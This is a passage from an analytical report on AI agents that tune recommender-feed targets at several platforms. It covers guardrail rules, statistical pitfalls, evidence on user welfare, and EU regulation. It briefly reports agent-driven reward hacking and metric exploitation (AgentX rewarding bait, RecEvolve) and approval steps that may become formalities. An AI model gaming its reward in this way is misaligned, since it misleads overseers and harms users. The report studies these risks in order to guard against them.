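The combined score is positive, so the change passes. If the company had instead capped the fall in the number of returning users at 0.10%, the change would have failed. Under the combined score, it would fail only if the weight on returning users were above about 3.3. Choosing these weights is therefore much like choosing the weights in a value model, except that these weights determine which changes launch.

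Lao and colleagues defend the combined score as a way to avoid rejecting good changes because of noise, which is a real problem when a company checks many metrics. Suppose a harmless change has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant fall on any one guardrail. With 20 independent guardrails, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%, compared with 2.5% for a single combined score. If any alarm stops a launch, the company will lose many good changes.

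But the company could also reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence of a fall on each guardrail, as ShareChat did when it used three metrics together. Requiring a significance level of 0.125% on each of the 20 guardrails would bring the total chance of a false alarm back to about 2.5%, though the company would also miss more small but real losses. A combined score can pass a change even when everyone agrees that the loss is real, and the need to handle noise doesn't justify that.

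Repeated launches make this more serious. Ten changes that each reduced the number of returning users by 0.15% would together reduce it by about 1.5%, even though every change had passed. The exception process also makes the rules loosest for changes with the largest gains, including any that raise app time by making it harder to stop watching. As with YouTube's rewards, a harm that no metric covers can't count against a change.

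The alternative is to set limits that gains can't offset. *AutoLR* rejects any candidate that breaks a guardrail, however well it does on the main score. Wu and colleagues define their task at Google Discover as raising the primary metrics while keeping the secondary ones at or above set levels. AgentX has one strict rule of this kind. If a test covers both Kuaishou and a second app, Kuaishou Nebula, a guardrail violation in either app blocks a "keep" verdict.

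A/B Agent uses a rule between the two approaches:

utility = weighted gains on core metrics − λ × weighted losses on guardrails

Here λ sets how heavily losses count. A rise in one guardrail metric can't offset a fall in another, but a rise in a core metric can. In the invented example, if app time is the core metric and λ is 1, the change scores 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. The increase in revenue adds nothing to the score because revenue is a guardrail. If λ is 2, the score is −0.20.

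A/B Agent's live tests also show why it can be risky to judge an experiment mainly by the guardrails of its own area. Its first two strategies raised sales from shopping videos by an estimated 1.1% and 2.6%, while sales from live streams fell by an estimated 1.2% and 1.1%. The falls could be due to chance, since both confidence intervals included zero. But they are large enough that Kuaishou would want to know whether they were real, and a check limited to shopping videos wouldn't have shown them.

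The fifth strategy raised sales by 4.8% (interval 2.4% to 7.3%), compared with 2.7% (−0.2% to 5.6%) for a strategy designed by experts. The agent needed eight days and the experts fourteen. Jiang and colleagues say that the agent's strategy had positive effects on every guardrail, but all of those intervals include zero, so it is more accurate to say that the results show no clear harm. The sales intervals for the two strategies also overlap, so the agent's strategy may not have been better than the experts'.

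### Goals in written instructions at Google Discover

AgenticRecTune is narrower in scope than AgentX. It tunes the numerical settings that connect Discover's models at three stages: the first selection of items, the ranking, and the final adjustment for variety and other rules. Engineers have to retune these settings whenever a model changes.

An agent called the Actor reads the engineers' instructions, which explain each setting, its allowed range and the metrics to improve. It proposes several combinations of settings and gives a reason for each. A second agent, the Critic, removes weak or repetitive proposals. A third prepares the A/B tests and collects the results. Two more agents look for patterns in those results and add what they learn to the instructions for the next round.

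Bayesian optimisation can also search for good settings, but people have to express the goal as numbers first. A language model can work from a written description, so engineers can change the priorities by editing the text. Wu and colleagues don't compare the two methods on the same settings, so it isn't clear whether the agents find better values than Bayesian optimisation would.

In live tests, the agents' settings did better than those in use:

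| Stage | Engagement metric 1 | Engagement metric 2 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| First selection | +0.75% | +0.90% | +0.48% |
| Ranking | +0.62% | +0.19% | +0.06% |
| Final adjustment | +0.21% | +0.29% | +3.43% |

Wu and colleagues say that the gains are statistically significant, but they don't name the engagement metrics or give confidence intervals. The Critic seems to have helped. Without it, the first-stage gains were only 0.29%, 0.26% and 0.06%.

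When goals are written in words, the trade-off between metrics can depend partly on the language model. Wu and colleagues tested three versions of Gemini on the same final adjustment task. Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro raised engagement by almost the same amount, but variety rose by 3.43% with Gemini 3 Pro and 2.11% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of this difference may be noise. If it is real, a company could change how varied its feed is just by switching language models.

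The rules that the agents add can also stay in place after the goal behind them changes. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent learning that a large penalty for repetitive content reduces engagement. The agents can use such lessons to narrow the range of settings they try. If Google later decided that variety was worth some loss of engagement, the old rule could still steer the agents away from large penalties. Engineers can read the learned rules and could delete this one, but they would first have to realise that they needed to check for it.

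Engineers write the system's goals and initial instructions, and a person has to review each test before it starts. This contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that the system "no longer requires human effort".

### Agents that only advise on the weights at Tencent

RecSys Factory gives agents the least freedom over the ranking. Ao and colleagues describe the principle as autonomy at decision points. The agent follows fixed procedures and, at set points, makes limited choices such as which data table to refresh.

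One of its uses is on a page people see after paying, where up to 46 offers compete for four places. Each offer has a weight that helps determine its rank. Business staff adjust these weights themselves, about 920 times in 30 days, and must stay within approved limits.

Before changing a weight, an operator can ask the agent in ordinary language what would happen if, for instance, the weight rose from 0.45 to 0.80. The agent recalculates which offer would have come first in about 12 million records from that day, usually in about three seconds, and estimates the effect on revenue. It can also search for changes that would raise total revenue without reducing revenue per thousand views, but it can't apply them. It once recommended changes to four offers, and the operator adopted three. Ao and colleagues say that revenue moved in the predicted direction over the next two weeks, though they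 leave a full comparison for later work.

The agent also found that people had less control over the ranking than they thought. One offer's weight in the live system was 1/67 of the value staff had set, because separate software that limits how often offers appear was reducing it. An operator who raised that weight and saw little effect could easily have concluded that users didn't want the offer.

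### How much a human approval is worth

AgentX automates most of the path to launch, but its instructions leave several steps to people. The agent that starts a live test has to ask a person for the experiment's name and isn't allowed to create the experiment itself. It also needs explicit permission before it extends a change to more users. These steps let a person stop a launch, but they don't require anyone to consider whether the change is good for users.

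Jiang and colleagues state this limit more explicitly. In A/B Agent, human experts check for risks to the system and can block a strategy, but they don't modify it or judge its benefits. No one reassesses those benefits before the live test, so the goal and the weights in the utility formula have to reflect everything that matters about the outcome.

NetEase leaves more of that judgement to people. AutoLR works by itself until it has tested a change on past data. Engineers then decide which changes to test live, and the live results go through a launch review before any change reaches all users. Over several months, AutoLR completed 1,586 evaluations on past data, and nine changes with positive live results reached a launch review.

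Errors can build up before engineers see any results. When a change scores well on past data, AutoLR makes it the starting point for later experiments. Suppose 20 changes in a row have no effect, but their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If every new high score becomes the reference, the reference score will rise by about 0.19 points on average, although nothing has improved. *AutoLR* calls this a "KEEP ratchet". A live test against the current system can show that the progress wasn't real, but by then the agents may have based many experiments on it.

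Ao and colleagues give two reasons for keeping a person in the process at Tencent. Their agent sometimes produced a sensible diagnosis that broke a business rule it had no access to. Operators also knew of constraints or plans that nobody had written down, such as a regulatory freeze or an upcoming campaign. When a training run fails, the agent therefore sends the operator a card with a diagnosis and a suggested fix, and waits for approval. If the agent's confidence is below 0.4, the operator has to write a fix instead of approving the suggested one.

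Ao and colleagues have tried these cards only in a pilot of 16 runs with test users, so they don't yet know how often operators would disagree with the agent. Their impression was that campaign managers tended to treat its suggestions as authoritative, while engineers treated them as ideas to edit. If that holds in regular use, the approval step would be close to a formality when campaign managers do the approving, and would work as a check mainly with engineers.

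## Checking whether the chosen target serves users

When people stop judging each change by its effect on users, whether the feed is good for users depends largely on the measure that the software increases. At Kuaishou, the experts who review A/B Agent's strategies look only for risks to the system, and at Tencent, campaign managers tended to accept whatever the agent suggested.

Automation could produce better targets than a committee did. Software can aim for return visits instead of clicks, though people may keep returning to a feed that does them no good. It can combine more signals than people could weigh by hand, but this wider search may exploit the flaws in a metric sooner. It can also settle by experiment what staff used to settle by intuition, which may leave fewer people discussing what the goal should be.

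### Returning and benefiting

Long-term targets seem to discourage clickbait. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos and when Facebook removed some quality scores, a target measured over a few weeks would have favoured worse content, but the longer-run results favoured better content.

But people can keep returning to something that makes them feel slightly worse. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, report two large randomised experiments from the weeks before the 2020 US election. In the Facebook experiment, one group gave up the app for six weeks, while a control group gave it up for only the first week. The six-week group scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. In the Instagram experiment, the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations. Many people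 in the control groups presumably went back to the apps after a week, and a retention metric would count them as successes.

These effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. The index also leaves out things people may get from Facebook, such as news and contact with friends. Rai adds in *Quitting Facebook, Instagram?* that people who left Instagram moved some of their time to apps such as TikTok and YouTube, so the Instagram experiment partly compared one feed with others. Neither experiment tested a different ranking, so the results don't show that the choice of target caused the harm.

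*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how engagement and benefit can diverge even when a platform only wants to make its users happy. In its mathematical model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. The impulsive side continues to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. The considered side decides whether to open the app, and whether to continue when the last item didn't appeal to the impulsive side. The researchers take the considered side's preferences as the user's real ones.

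A visit has two phases. In the first, the user still gets something out of the content. After each item there is a probability q that this continues, so the phase lasts 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average. In the second phase, the user has had enough but keeps scrolling for as long as each item triggers the impulse, which happens with probability p. If v is the average value of an item in the first phase and W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing, then on average

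items per visit = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

value of a visit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

The user stays away if the expected value is negative. Here are some invented cases with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8:

| Chance that an item triggers the impulse (p) | Items per visit | Value of a visit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | User stays away | 0 |

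A platform that maximised the length of visits would settle on 10 items, where the user gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this always happens in their model if p is the only thing the platform can change. If the platform instead keeps p at 0 and raises q to 0.9, by finding content that stays worthwhile for longer, visits also grow to 10 items, but their value doubles to 10. The length of visits alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

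Maximising engagement works well in the model when no content is very compulsive and all of it has roughly the same value. So the same target can be good for one kind of content and bad for another. Some evidence of the bad case comes from Facebook. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2018 note in which Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like those posts.

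The number of people who return is a better target than the length of their visits, because users in the model stay away once a visit is worth less than the alternatives. But it is slow to show harm. Suppose 100 people differ in what else they could be doing, with W spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5:

| p | People who visit | Items per visit | Total value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 500 |
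| 0.625 | 100 | 6.7 | 333 |
| 0.83 | 50 | 10 | 125 |

In the second row, nobody has left and visits are a third longer, yet users get a third less out of them. A return visit shows only that the person expected it to be better than the alternative, not by how much. For real people it may not show even that, because users in the model know before they open the app how much time they will waste, whereas someone who opens it out of habit may return to visits that make them worse off.

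### Goodhart's law and wider searches

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose each item's score is its true value to users plus an independent error. Both average zero, have equal variance and follow a normal distribution. Then

expected value = score × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of error)

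An item that scores 3 has an expected value of 1.5, because on average half of a high score is error. If the error had three times the variance of the value, the expected value would be 0.75.

Using more signals can reduce this problem. If a company averages two such measures with independent errors, the variance of the error halves, and an item with an average score of 3 has an expected value of 2. This is the best statistical argument for letting software combine many signals. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the signals share. For example, starting the next video automatically could raise viewing time, completed videos and visit length together without making anyone happier.

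Even with one noisy measure, the item with the highest score is still the best choice on average. The danger comes from rare cases where the measure is badly wrong. Suppose a program tries many ranking formulas and keeps the one with the highest score. Value and error each have a variance of 1. In the last column, one formula in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the metric, so it scores 10 although its true value is −1:

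| Formulas tried | Average winning score, no flaw | Average value of the winner, no flaw | Average value of the winner, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

A wider search always finds a better formula when the flaw is absent, although the gap between score and value grows. With the flaw, trying 100 formulas is better than trying 10, but trying 1,000 is much worse, because the search will probably find one that exploits the flaw. A team that could test only ten formulas would almost never find such a formula.

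Some deployed systems have had problems of this kind. AgentX's first attempt to reward sharing and saving may have rewarded bait, according to its own agent, and Google's team had to deal with reward hacking in RecEvolve. The companies' papers don't compare how often engineers and automated searches exploit a metric by accident. Engineers did so before, as when Facebook gave reactions a weight that favoured posts people were angry about. The arithmetic supports only the claim that, for a given metric, the risk grows with the number of things tried.

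### Choosing winners from many tests

A company that runs many tests will also launch changes that do nothing. At the usual 5% level, a change with no effect has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better and the same chance of looking significantly worse. YouTube's agents run about 100 experiments a week. If each went to a live test and none of the changes had any effect, two or three a week could still look like improvements.

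When a change does work, a significant test result will, on average, overstate its gain. Suppose a change truly raises the target by 0.05%, and the test has a standard error of 0.05%. The result is significant only if the measured gain is at least 0.098%, about twice the true gain. This happens in about 17% of tests, and their average measured gain is 0.125%.

Now suppose a company tests 1,000 changes, of which 100 have this real gain and 900 have no effect:

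| | Changes tested | Significant gains | Combined measured gain | Combined true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 900 | 22.5 | 2.6% | 0 |
| Real gain of 0.05% | 100 | 17 | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 39 | 4.7% | 0.8% |

More than half of the launches have no effect, and the company's estimate of its total gain is almost six times the true gain. In practice, both figures depend on how many ideas are good and how precise the tests are, which companies rarely publish.

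The same noise can hide harm. If a change lowers a guardrail metric by 0.05% and the standard error is again 0.05%, the test has about a 17% chance of showing a significant fall. The other 83% of the time, the company will see no clear harm and may launch the change. The absence of significant guardrail losses is therefore weak evidence that a change is safe, unless the tests were large enough to detect the losses that matter.

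### Targets that reward changing the user

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people's preferences stay the same. But a feed can change what people like, and a long-term target may reward the feed for doing so.

Suppose a feed recommends one video per visit, and a user has a 60% chance of watching a science video and a 30% chance of watching celebrity gossip. If the feed shows gossip on the first two visits, the user develops a taste for it, and the chance of watching it rises to 90%. A system that maximises viewing on the next visit alone will choose science. Over ten visits, however, the user would watch 6 videos on average if shown only science and 2 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.9 = 7.8 if shown only gossip, so a system that maximises viewing over all ten visits will choose gossip.

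The system can learn to do this without anyone intending it, from data in which people who saw gossip later watched more. It doesn't need to plan far ahead either. A company that compares many short-sighted ranking models and keeps the one with the most active users after three months may select one that changes people's tastes. Giving later visits less weight reduces the incentive to change tastes. If each visit counts half as much as the one before, science again scores higher than gossip, by 1.2 to 0.9.

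Pinterest already rewards its ranking model when someone starts using the service for something new. Users may welcome this, since people often enjoy discovering new interests, but the reward is the same whether the new interest is gossip or chess. Preference change is hard to judge because users may give different answers before and after it. Someone who watches science videos might have said no in advance to a feed full of gossip, but a satisfaction survey three months later could show that they are delighted with it.

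The best recent evidence that a feed can have lasting effects of this sort comes from a field experiment on X. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes switching the algorithm on for some users of the chronological feed and off for some users of the algorithmic feed. The experiment took place in 2023 and included 4,965 active users in the United States, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*.

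People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off didn't produce the opposite change. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm promoted conservative content, which led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

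The researchers detected no effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of them works, suggests that such loyalties may take longer to change than the several weeks the experiment lasted. The results show that a ranking can alter what people later choose to see, but not that X's target rewarded the change or that the change made people use X more.

### Evidence instead of intuition

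Facebook staff chose several of the hand-set weights quite informally, which reflects poorly on human judgement. A rule that every change must do better in a test would at least have required them to collect evidence. Automated search also found News Feed settings that beat the ones staff had tuned by hand.

People have to discuss how much of one good thing is worth giving up for another, because a test can't settle this. Faster searches leave fewer occasions for that discussion. Meta's four-hour tuning tests, for example, run one after another without human review. In principle, automation could free up time to discuss the goal properly, but the companies' papers mostly report using it to run more experiments.

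Discussion seems to work best when people have evidence about something other than the target, and more discussion does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Facebook kept rewarding angry reactions for years after a staff member's early warning, and the case for stopping became much stronger once data scientists had measured misinformation separately from engagement.

### What independent experiments have found

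Outside researchers have collected some of this evidence, usually with browser extensions that record or rearrange a feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted.

Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users. For each, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which feed each came from. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, how it made them feel and, if it was political, how they felt about each side after reading it.

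| Measure | Algorithm compared with most recent tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |

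Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the service. Users slightly preferred its choices overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the most recent ones. Reading the algorithm's tweets made people feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the three negative emotions to decrease, reasoning that platforms test for retention and people return to things that make them feel good. The result is evidence that testing for retention does not by itself remove content that upsets people.

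The researchers then took each person's roughly 20 tweets and picked the ten the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it had fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A target based on what people say they want could therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties by choosing the less hostile tweet, they greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

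These results cover one moment in 2023 and a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. Participants also had to rate every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. The algorithm had already chosen half of the tweets available for the alternative feed, so a company with a larger supply might build a better one.

In a later experiment, Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked participants' X feeds in real time to show them more or less content expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024). Reducing this content made participants feel about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale.

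In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer and broader test around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the usual ranking or one of five alternatives. A browser extension applied the alternatives to Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers for up to six months. Two alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about each party, and a fourth replaced them with posts likely to interest both sides. The fifth added news from reliable sources.

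| Outcome | Average effect of the five rankings |
|---|---|
| Hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Positive experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.2 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Well-being | No detectable effect |

The result for X is encouraging because it suggests that a feed can become less divisive without people using it less. The fall in hostility is less certain than the change in time on X, because it was significant only at the 5% level and the researchers tested ten main outcomes. But it agrees with what Piccardi and colleagues found, and hostility fell under all five rankings. Stray and colleagues think the effect would be larger if a platform made the change for everyone, since the extension couldn't alter phone apps or give creators a reason to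 post differently.

The experiment also shows why one measure of benefit isn't enough. Adding news reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations and worsened people's reported experiences by 0.068, in both cases more than any other ranking. A program that only minimised hostility would therefore choose the ranking that most worsened people's experiences. Promoting constructive posts and demoting outrage reduced hostility by almost as much without significantly worsening reported experiences, so it looks like the better compromise.

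Several experiments that Meta ran with academics around the 2020 election found no effect on polarisation from chronological feeds, fewer reshares or fewer posts from like-minded sources. Ranking may have only a small effect on attitudes. Alternatively, the algorithm may already have had its effect before the experiments began, as the results from X would lead us to expect.

Researchers outside a platform can rarely change its optimisation target. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a collaboration with Meta employees that comes closer to doing so by making Facebook's ranking respond to volunteers' feedback over several months. The published summary announces the study but gives no results.

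### A procedure for checking a target

Before a search begins, the company should choose a measure of users' welfare and keep it out of the reward, the value model, the proxy metric and any combined guardrail score in which gains can offset losses. Otherwise, the search will start to exploit the measure's errors too. YouTube didn't name the metrics behind its agents' rewards, so outsiders can't tell whether it had a separate welfare measure.

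A platform can ask people how long they wanted to spend in the app and compare the answer with how long they stayed. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the difference is the part of the visit driven by impulse. Someone who wanted to see 5 items and saw 10 spent half the visit on content they would rather have skipped. The difference would make a bad optimisation target because it falls to zero when everybody leaves. The researchers also suggest checking whether people are more or less satisfied after longer visits, and whether they tend to leave as soon as the app suggests a break. If they tend to leave at that point, they were probably staying on impulse.

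No survey will capture harms that people don't notice, or harms to others. For example, a user may enjoy a feed that makes them more hostile to their neighbours. The measure can also become a target indirectly. If managers cancel every change that lowers it, they will gradually select changes that happen to score well on it. It is therefore safer to use the measure for occasional checks on the whole system than for approving each launch.

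A second reason to check the whole system is that welfare surveys can't detect the effect of one small change. Leaving Facebook for six weeks had a benefit of 0.06 standard deviations, and an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size requires about 4,400 answers per group. If one adjustment to the ranking had a twentieth of that effect, the company would need about 1.7 million answers per group. The combined effect of a year's adjustments could be large enough to measure, so the company should keep a randomly chosen holdout group on the old system and compare its welfare with everyone else's. Moehring and colleagues recommend running such holdouts continuously, for at least 12 months each.

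Holdouts can also miss some of the harm a new target does. If the target encourages creators to post more outrage, people in the holdout will see some of those posts, and the comparison will understate the harm. The old algorithm may also still affect existing users, as it did on X, so the company should include people who have just joined. It should also survey people who leave, because their departure can raise the average rating even if nobody is better off. If 900 users rate their experience 7 out of 10 and 100 rate it 2, the average is 6.5. When the unhappy 100 quit, the average among active users rises to 7.

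A holdout can't show which launches worked, so the company should also repeat its successful tests on new users. If it retested each of the 39 apparent improvements from the earlier example with four times as many people, about nine would pass, and nearly all of those would be real. However, about eight of the 17 real improvements would fail the second test. Repeating a test also doesn't fix a flawed metric. It will expose a sign error caused by chance, but if autoplay really does raise viewing time, it will do so in every test, whether or not it benefits users.

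The company should then look at the results for different groups of users. In Allcott and colleagues' exploratory analysis, the benefit of leaving Facebook came from people over 35, and the benefit of leaving Instagram came from women under 25. An average across all users can make such an effect look trivial. If women under 25 were 15% of the Instagram sample and the only people affected, an average improvement of 0.041 standard deviations would mean an improvement of about 0.27 for them. The company should repeat the test on any group that looks harmed before drawing a conclusion, because some groups will seem to suffer by chance.

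Analysing results by age and sex won't reveal every group that matters. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray and colleagues discuss someone with an eating disorder who wants to see dieting videos. This person's clicks, return visits and survey answers might all favour the videos that make them ill. A company could look for such harm by studying people at risk, but it would have to infer or ask about their health, which raises privacy problems. It would also have to decide whether to override what they say they want.

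Finally, the company needs a stopping rule, written before it knows the results. The rule might pause the search if the target has risen since the last check but welfare has fallen by more than a set amount relative to the holdout. This would address the problem in the flawed-metric example, where trying 100 formulas helped users but trying 1,000 mostly undid the benefit. The company should set the limit in advance because it will find it harder to give up a gain it has already made. In 2020, according to Stepanov's memo, Facebook wouldn't accept a material loss in meaningful social interactions for a wider reduction in false content.

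The company should also fix in advance how often it will look at the results. If there is no real difference and it checks ten times as the data builds up, at the usual 5% level, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Stricter limits at each check solve this but delay the response to real harm. A stopping rule will also miss any harm that stays below its limit or appears after the last check, and stopping an experiment can't reverse every effect. The X users who had started following new accounts kept following them after the algorithm was switched off in the experiment.

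## Outside scrutiny and user control of the target

The company controls the holdout groups, the welfare surveys and the stopping rule, so users have to take its word for the results. To judge a target that software chose, an outsider would need to know six things:

- The north star metric, such as survey ratings or viewing time.
- The candidate signals, including any that the search rejected.
- The selection rule, which decides which candidates the program keeps.
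- The constraints, including whether a gain on one measure can pay for a loss on another.
- The version history, because a description of the formula can quickly go out of date.
- The results of long tests.

Edelson, Haugen and McCoy argue in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nobody outside the companies can collect meaningful data on the outcomes of feeds, whereas independent agencies can crash-test cars. They propose "Feed Cards", modelled on the window stickers of new cars, which would describe where a feed's posts come from, what data it uses and what it optimises for. The browser-extension experiments show that outsiders can measure some outcomes but usually can't tell which target produced them.

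### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets rules for online services and adds duties for "very large" platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU. Several of its articles apply to ranking.

Article 27 covers online platforms in general. It requires them to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions (text reprinted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). They must give the most significant criteria and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance. According to the law firm Freshfields, they do not have to list every parameter or explain how the system weights each one.

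On that reading, frequent retuning hardly affects what a company has to publish. Suppose a program raises the weight of a comment from the equivalent of 5 likes to 8. Predicted comments were a main parameter before the change and still are, so the company doesn't have to update its terms, even if it makes changes like this every week.

The duty to give reasons could reveal more. When a program sets the weights, the reason for them is that they did best on a particular metric, so a proper explanation ought to name that metric. In early 2025, Moehring and colleagues reviewed companies' disclosures for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington, and found that none named the metrics it used to evaluate its recommender system. Only TikTok and Snap gave any information about which signals counted most, and both put engagement first.

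YouTube's new reward factor, which an agent wrote as code, might well count as a main parameter. But a sentence such as "we consider whether you are actively using the service" could be enough to describe it, and readers wouldn't know from that what kind of inactivity the factor penalises.

Articles 34 and 35 apply only to very large platforms and search engines, which must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. In Peers's (2026) summary, these risks include harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must assess the risks every year, and before introducing a function likely to have a critical impact on them.

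At their usual rate, YouTube's agents would run some 5,200 experiments between annual assessments. Few if any would count as critical on their own, but their combined effect could be large. A useful assessment would therefore have to examine the process: which metrics the agents may pursue, which guardrails apply and who can stop a launch. The duty concerns the effects of the service, so it applies to the company even when an agent wrote the code.

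Peers also lists duties to commission independent audits, give researchers access to data and explain algorithms to regulators. Agents could make that last duty easier to fulfil. YouTube's agents keep an experiment journal, which is a more complete history than Facebook seems to have had for its reaction weights. A regulator who obtained such a journal could see which rewards the system had rejected and why.

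Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option for each recommender system that is "not based on profiling". Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. Of the three duties, this one depends least on knowing the weights, since a user can leave the personalised feed however often the company retunes it. But it only limits the data the feed can use, and the company can still choose what the feed optimises. For example, a feed could comply and still maximise viewing time by showing everyone in France the videos with the most predicted viewing time there.

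Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, its duties to offer such an option and to publish an archive of its advertisements. The court dismissed the action in November 2025 (*Amazon EU Sarl v Commission*).

### What regulators and courts have said about targets

The European Commission began investigating TikTok in February 2024 and on 6 February 2026 published preliminary findings that TikTok's design was addictive and breached the Digital Services Act. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a "highly personalized" recommender system, according to Isola's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (2026). The Commission also said that TikTok hadn't properly assessed the risks of its design and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss, according to Help Net Security's *TikTok under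 EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm* (2026).

The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt "its recommender system", according to a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*. This leaves open which ranking signals TikTok should drop and what it should optimise instead. Jacobs's *Europe is coming after infinite scroll* reports that Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute thought the changes could range from new default settings to a ban on a particular feature.

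Removing a feature may not be enough if a company tunes its ranking automatically. If the tuning program still maximises viewing time after infinite scroll is removed, it will favour settings that recover the lost viewing time. Changing the target would address this more directly, as would a limit on late-night use that applies regardless of gains on other measures.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for sales of $186 billion in 2025. On sales of that size, the maximum fine would be about $11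 billion.

The Commission has since issued two similar findings. In July 2026 it accused Facebook and Instagram of addictive design, again focusing on autoplay and infinite scroll. These preliminary findings don't bind Meta, although Stanciuc's *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026) describes the Commission as ordering the company to disable both features. In November the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had breached the Act through the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender system (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). This finding concerns ranking more directly than the earlier ones did.

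The allegation is that TikTok failed to assess and reduce the risk of people repeatedly seeing content that can harm their mental health, especially young users and vulnerable adults. Dittmer (2026), who argues for binding design rules in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, says this echoes two Amnesty International studies, which found that the feed could draw children who engaged with mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. Outsiders can test for this kind of harm without knowing any weights, by recording the sequence of videos a feed shows. A company could also make it a constraint, for example by capping the share of a person's feed that covers self-harm. But the finding doesn't make it unlawful to optimise for viewing time.

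These cases may take a long time. Jacobs notes that more than a year passed between the Commission's initial findings against X and its formal ruling. That case, which did not concern feed ranking, ended in December 2025 with a fine of £104 million, the first under the Act according to Computer Weekly.

In the United States, constitutional protection of speech limits what legislators can require. Moehring and colleagues describe a late 2024 ruling by a federal court that allowed California to restrict algorithmic feeds for minors but blocked other parts of the law. The judge distinguished the parts of an algorithm that convey a point of view, such as moderation decisions, from functional parts, such as optimisation for time spent. If other courts accept this distinction, regulating a target should be easier than regulating which opinions a feed promotes. A company would presumably also find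 it harder to present a weight as its own speech if a program had chosen the weight based on test results.

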